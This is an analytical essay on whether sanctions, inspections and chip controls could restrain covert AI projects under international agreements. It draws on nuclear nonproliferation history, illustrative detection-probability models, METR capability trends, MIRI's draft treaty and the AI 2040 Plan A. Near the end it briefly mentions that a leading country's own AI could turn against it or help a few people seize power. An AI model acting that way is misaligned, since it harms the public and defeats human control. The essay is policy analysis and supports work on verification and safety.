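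The evidence that an AI company is complying with limits is often its most valuable secret. To be sure what a training run produced, an inspector would want to see the code, the data and the finished model. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without removing any, but someone who copies a model has everything its developer spent years making. Armed forces may also not want to reveal where their chips are, after Iran's declared enrichment plants became targets in 2025.

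In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, were pessimistic about AI agreements for reasons like these. Harack and colleagues reply that such work did not consider technology that can check a secret without revealing it. One version is a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The company would load its model, the inspectors would load their tests, and the computer would output only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a simple form of this with the AI company Anthropic.

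The reply is convincing in principle, and nuclear inspectors never had a tool like the sealed computer. But both sides would have to trust it, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions. The technology also works only on chips that a government has declared. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors would still have to enter military bases and private buildings, where Coe and Vaynman's problem is as serious as it was in Iraq.

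### Does AI help those who search or those who hide?

AI could change the search as well as being the thing that inspectors are looking for. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a simple model of the contest between states that hide nuclear programs and the agencies that try to find them. It gives each side a score that changes over time and subtracts one from the other:

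relative advantage = hiders' capability − searchers' capability

A negative result means that searchers are ahead. Allison and Herzog start the hiders at 20 and the searchers at 50, for a result of −30, because most experts think detection has the advantage today. The model is a way to think about the contest, not a forecast, and its scores are not measurements of anything.

In the model, the two sides improve in different ways. Companies keep developing general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and a state with a secret program can use it too, so the hiders' score rises quickly and smoothly, then levels off. Governments and inspectors tend to improve in jumps after a crisis, as with the Additional Protocol, which followed the discovery of Iraq's program.

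Suppose the hiders' score grows by 20 percent a year, reaching about 50 after five years, 60 after six and 72 after seven. If the searchers stayed at 50, they would fall behind in the sixth year. If a major reform raised their score to 65 in the fifth year, they would fall behind in the seventh, so the reform would gain them only one year. These growth rates are invented, and slower growth for the hiders would change the result.

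Growth could be slower if governments struggle to make good use of AI in nuclear programs. Montgomery thinks they may, just as some did with secret foreign help. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is already so widely used commercially that most states will have people who know how to work with it. AI also helps those searching for covert programs. The organization that monitors nuclear tests uses it to tell explosions from earthquakes, and intelligence agencies use similar software to find suspicious purchases in trade records.

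The model concerns nuclear programs, and a covert AI project might benefit more from AI than they would. Enriching uranium still requires a plant, whereas AI can do AI research, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Searchers could use AI to review code and inspection records far faster than people can, but mostly for sites they already know about.

They would still need to learn about the other sites, and human informants may become more important for that. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make it cheap to collect information by technical means but will also flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. Informants exposed Taiwan's program and the Khan network, and a covert AI project that still needed hundreds of researchers could be exposed the same way. If AI did most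 of the research, far fewer people would know about the project, and searchers would have fewer potential informants at a time when they relied on them more.

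## How long could enforcement short of force hold back unauthorized AI development?

How long a hidden AI project takes matters as much as how well outsiders search for it. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why.

Suppose that outsiders have the same chance, h, of finding a project in each year it runs, and that the project needs T years. Its chance of finishing before anyone finds it is:

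(1 − h)^T

If monitors have a 20 percent chance of catching a project each year (h = 0.2), an eight-year project escapes about 17 percent of the time and a two-year project 64 percent. To bring the two-year figure down to 17 percent, monitors would need a yearly chance of 59 percent.

Several governments or companies might try. With five independent eight-year attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is:

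1 − (1 − 0.168)^5 = about 0.60

With five two-year attempts, it is over 99 percent.

Real attempts would probably not be independent, just as Khan's customers were not. If five AI projects relied on the same smuggler, and outsiders found either all of them or none, the chance that at least one would escape detection would fall from 60 percent to 17 percent. But one secret project can also lead to others, because a government that hears of a rival's project has a reason to start its own.

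The chance of discovery would not stay constant either. Diverting thousands of chips is probably the riskiest stage, and a government that hid its chips before an agreement began would already have completed it. Some governments would also hide their projects better than others. Suppose half of all projects are careless and half are careful, and outsiders have a 35 percent chance each year of finding a careless one and a 5 percent chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 20 percent, but about 35 percent of eight-year projects would now escape discovery, nearly all of them careful ones.

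The model also counts every project that is found as stopped. Miller found that sanctions stopped an existing nuclear program in only three of 22 cases. If governments stopped the AI projects they found at the same rate, outsiders would find 83 percent of eight-year projects, but 89 percent would still finish. Governments might do better against a project that still needed to import chips, but probably not against one that already had enough.

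### How do nuclear lags compare with the pace of AI?

In the seven nuclear programs compared earlier, the median lag was about five years to the first suspicion and 18 years to proof by inspectors. In the model, those medians correspond to a yearly chance of about 13 percent for suspicion and 4 percent for proof. At those rates, a two-year project would avoid suspicion 76 percent of the time and proof 93 percent of the time. A large AI project may be much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, and it would need to be for searchers to have a good chance of finding it in so much less time.

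METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour on the earlier tasks in March 2025. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tried, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

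If that trend continued for two years, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. The IAEA has already gone 17 months without seeing the bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

Some of the speed comes from using AI to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

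These measurements describe companies with enormous numbers of chips, and a covert project would improve much more slowly. They matter mainly because the companies' progress affects where a covert project would start. If companies have almost reached a dangerous level of AI when an agreement begins, a hidden team that knows their methods would have only the last part of the work left to do.

How quickly a covert team could develop unauthorized AI depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubled pace of research rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power holds it back, since AI labor has already sped it up a great deal. But a shortage could still slow progress later. It would probably slow a covert team much sooner than Anthropic, because the team would have far fewer chips.

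### When is it too late to find a project?

An agreement that detects a training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning" (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Nuclear inspectors usually had more time. When exiles exposed Natanz in 2002, Iran had not finished its pilot plant there, and governments had years to negotiate before it could enrich much uranium. An AI project with its chips already installed might be only months from finishing.

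Official procedures can take longer than a covert training run. The IAEA began to notice contradictions in North Korea's samples in July 1992, and the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, ten months later. In ten months, a developer with 10,000 hidden H100s could repeat GPT-4's training five times.

Even if governments discovered a project late, they could seize its chips, which would limit how many copies of the model the project could run and slow work on a successor. But copies could survive elsewhere, so Daley wants monitoring that works during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that governments agree on in advance.

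### How do better algorithms weaken limits on chips?

The longer an agreement lasts, the less computing power a cheater may need. MIRI's draft agreement relies on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

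Suppose a hidden stock of chips would need eight years to complete a certain training run with today's methods. The same chips would need only 2.7 years with the methods available a year later, and under 11 months with those available a year after that. If outsiders still had a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, its chance of finishing undetected would rise from 17 percent to 55 percent and then to 82 percent, even though the monitoring had not gotten worse.

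If efficiency tripled each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two in ten years. If limits on research slowed the gains to 30 percent a year, it would still need about 7,000 chips, which inspectors would have some hope of finding. This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and monitors might get no warning of another such jump.

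### MIRI's steps from sanctions to force

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead it, and it might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could substantially reduce the danger but might not give researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe.

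The draft sets much shorter deadlines than the nuclear treaties do. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. This is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the accused state cannot refuse an inspection.

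If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can also take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members are supposed to try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans first. The draft rules out regime change and permanent occupation, and members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet its conditions.

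MIRI does not expect enforcement short of force to be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues regard the threat of force as central to making the agreement work, and they cite Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. These are good evidence that governments will use force to stop a weapons program, but weaker evidence that force works. The strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to locate its enriched uranium, and UN weapons inspectors were out of Iraq for nearly four years after the 1998 bombing. The draft also presents early action as self-defense, but the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak.

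Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether the agreement would hold, even with force available. They think leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Why does Plan A expect a covert project to fall behind?

Plan A, the policy the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, aims for a shorter delay, from 2030 to 2040. Companies would keep improving their AI during most of that time, but slowly and in public.

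In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, and companies use roughly half of them for AI research. The pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, but the covert project needs more than a decade to reach it.

If progress depended on chips alone, a covert project with 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do what 100 million chips could do in one. In the scenario, the covert project moves much faster than that, partly because Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which the covert team can read. To limit how much this helps, the plan has companies improve their AI mostly by adding chips instead of inventing better algorithms.

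The permitted progress also makes cheating less rewarding. A team with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage over public companies that had many more and were still improving. Under a complete halt like MIRI's, the same team might pull ahead of everyone else. But Plan A would leave the world with far more computing power if the deal failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed that danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). If the deal collapsed, companies could resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. Under Plan A, governments would therefore destroy the data centers built since then. Kokotajlo was not sure that even a decade would be long enough to make superintelligence safe, and the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if it is not. Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance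 that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

Other people want a longer delay. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant estimated that strict limits on chip supply could often delay development by 15 to 30 years, even without a serious attempt to stop algorithms from improving. But if the computing a project needs kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 14 million in 15 years. The estimate makes sense only if a shortage of chips also greatly slows the discovery of better algorithms.

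### The politics of a deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique to which the AI Futures Project replied, argues that Plan A lacks a way to settle disputes. When American and Chinese regulators disagree in the scenario, their presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. Each country could also destroy much of the other's computing power, and might use that ability in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. According to the critique, China would be unlikely to accept this arrangement, since it was only about eight months behind the United States in AI and might expect to catch up.

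The AI Futures Project replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than a race, and that the country falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. The nuclear record suggests that better procedures would have a limited effect. Iran's 2015 deal had a detailed process for resolving disputes, but the United States still left under a new president who opposed it.

A more serious problem is that governments might not know when to act. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but a warning of dangerous AI would probably depend on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same objection to a different plan, in which rival countries would deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud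 service and think it was racing to build superintelligence. It might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that had cost much less than American ones.

This resembles the problem with Iraq's aluminum tubes, except that governments would have less time to resolve it.

Better monitoring may not make a deal easier to reach. Daley describes a cycle in which a government restricts inspectors' access because it fears spying. The resulting uncertainty gives opponents of the deal in the other country a reason to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground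 tests, which most needed inspections. MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

### Which nuclear cases held without force?

Enforcing an AI agreement would require holding back a capable government for years without attacking it, and a few nuclear cases are similar. The table compares these cases with two kinds of AI project on three conditions that helped enforcement.

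| Case | Few suppliers? | Dependent on the enforcer? | Slow program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1976–1988 | Yes | Heavily | Yes |
| Libya, 1992–2003 | Yes, mainly one network | Partly, for trade and investment | Yes |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1994–2002 | No | Very little | No, it already had the used fuel |
| Iran under the nuclear deal, 2016–2019 | No | Partly, for relief from sanctions | Yes, while it kept to the limits |
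| AI project in a smaller state | Yes, for new chips | Usually | Perhaps not |
| AI project in the United States or China | Less so | Very little | Perhaps not |

Taiwan, which met all three conditions, is the clearest success. Libya is a more doubtful example because its program was failing anyway. Iraq also stayed disarmed under sanctions after 1998, but war and inspections had already dismantled its program.

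The North Korean case shows that a freeze can last for years under poor conditions if inspectors stay on site and the other side keeps providing the agreed compensation. But that freeze, like the limits on Iran, depended on both sides continuing to want the deal.

Enforcement short of force may have worked mainly because these programs moved slowly. Taiwan promised three times in the 1970s to stop and later resumed work, and the United States still had time to catch it again in 1988. A two-year AI project could finish after a single broken promise, before anyone had another chance to stop it.

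The strongest reason to expect better results is that few companies make AI chips. This gives governments a real chance of holding back a smaller state for several years without force, provided that state has not already hidden a large stock of chips. Holding it back for decades would be much harder as algorithms improved.

### What about states that refuse to join?

MIRI proposes to attract members by giving them access to shared computing power for approved uses. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of AI services from those countries. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad, since even a few experienced researchers could make a big difference to a small program.

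MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is an awkward example, because severe sanctions made it poorer but did not stop it from building bombs. MIRI also wants an AI agreement to have at least as many members as the NPT. But India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea left it and built them too. Most people would still call the NPT a success because it has only a few holdouts, but MIRI believes that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. By that standard, an AI agreement with the NPT's record would have failed.

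The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because all four countries could make their own nuclear material but few countries could make their own advanced chips. An agreement that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would control nearly all of the current supply. But Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country in line would overtake them within a couple of years. Members would also have to keep outsiders from renting their chips over the internet.

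### Can anyone restrain a great power?

None of the successful nuclear cases involved a great power, and Russia has not opened a laboratory to inspectors despite sanctions over the Novichok poisonings. The United States and China would be even harder to pressure over AI, because both have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes, and other countries depend on them for trade.

Each would therefore have to restrain itself, at least while it thought the other was doing the same. Daley points out that a leading country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to give it a lasting advantage. Kokotajlo thinks the leader has a stronger reason for restraint than it did with nuclear weapons, because its own AI could turn against it or help a few people seize power at home. That is a good reason for a government that believes in the danger, but it would not restrain one that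 thought it could control whatever it built.

Shared fear of the technology could do more than any inspection by reducing the number of attempts. In the illustrative model, reducing the number of eight-year attempts from five to one lowers the chance that any will escape detection from 60 percent to 17 percent. But a single two-year attempt would still have a 64 percent chance of escaping detection. If outsiders caught a great power in time, they could impose sanctions, restart their own programs, or attack a nuclear-armed country.
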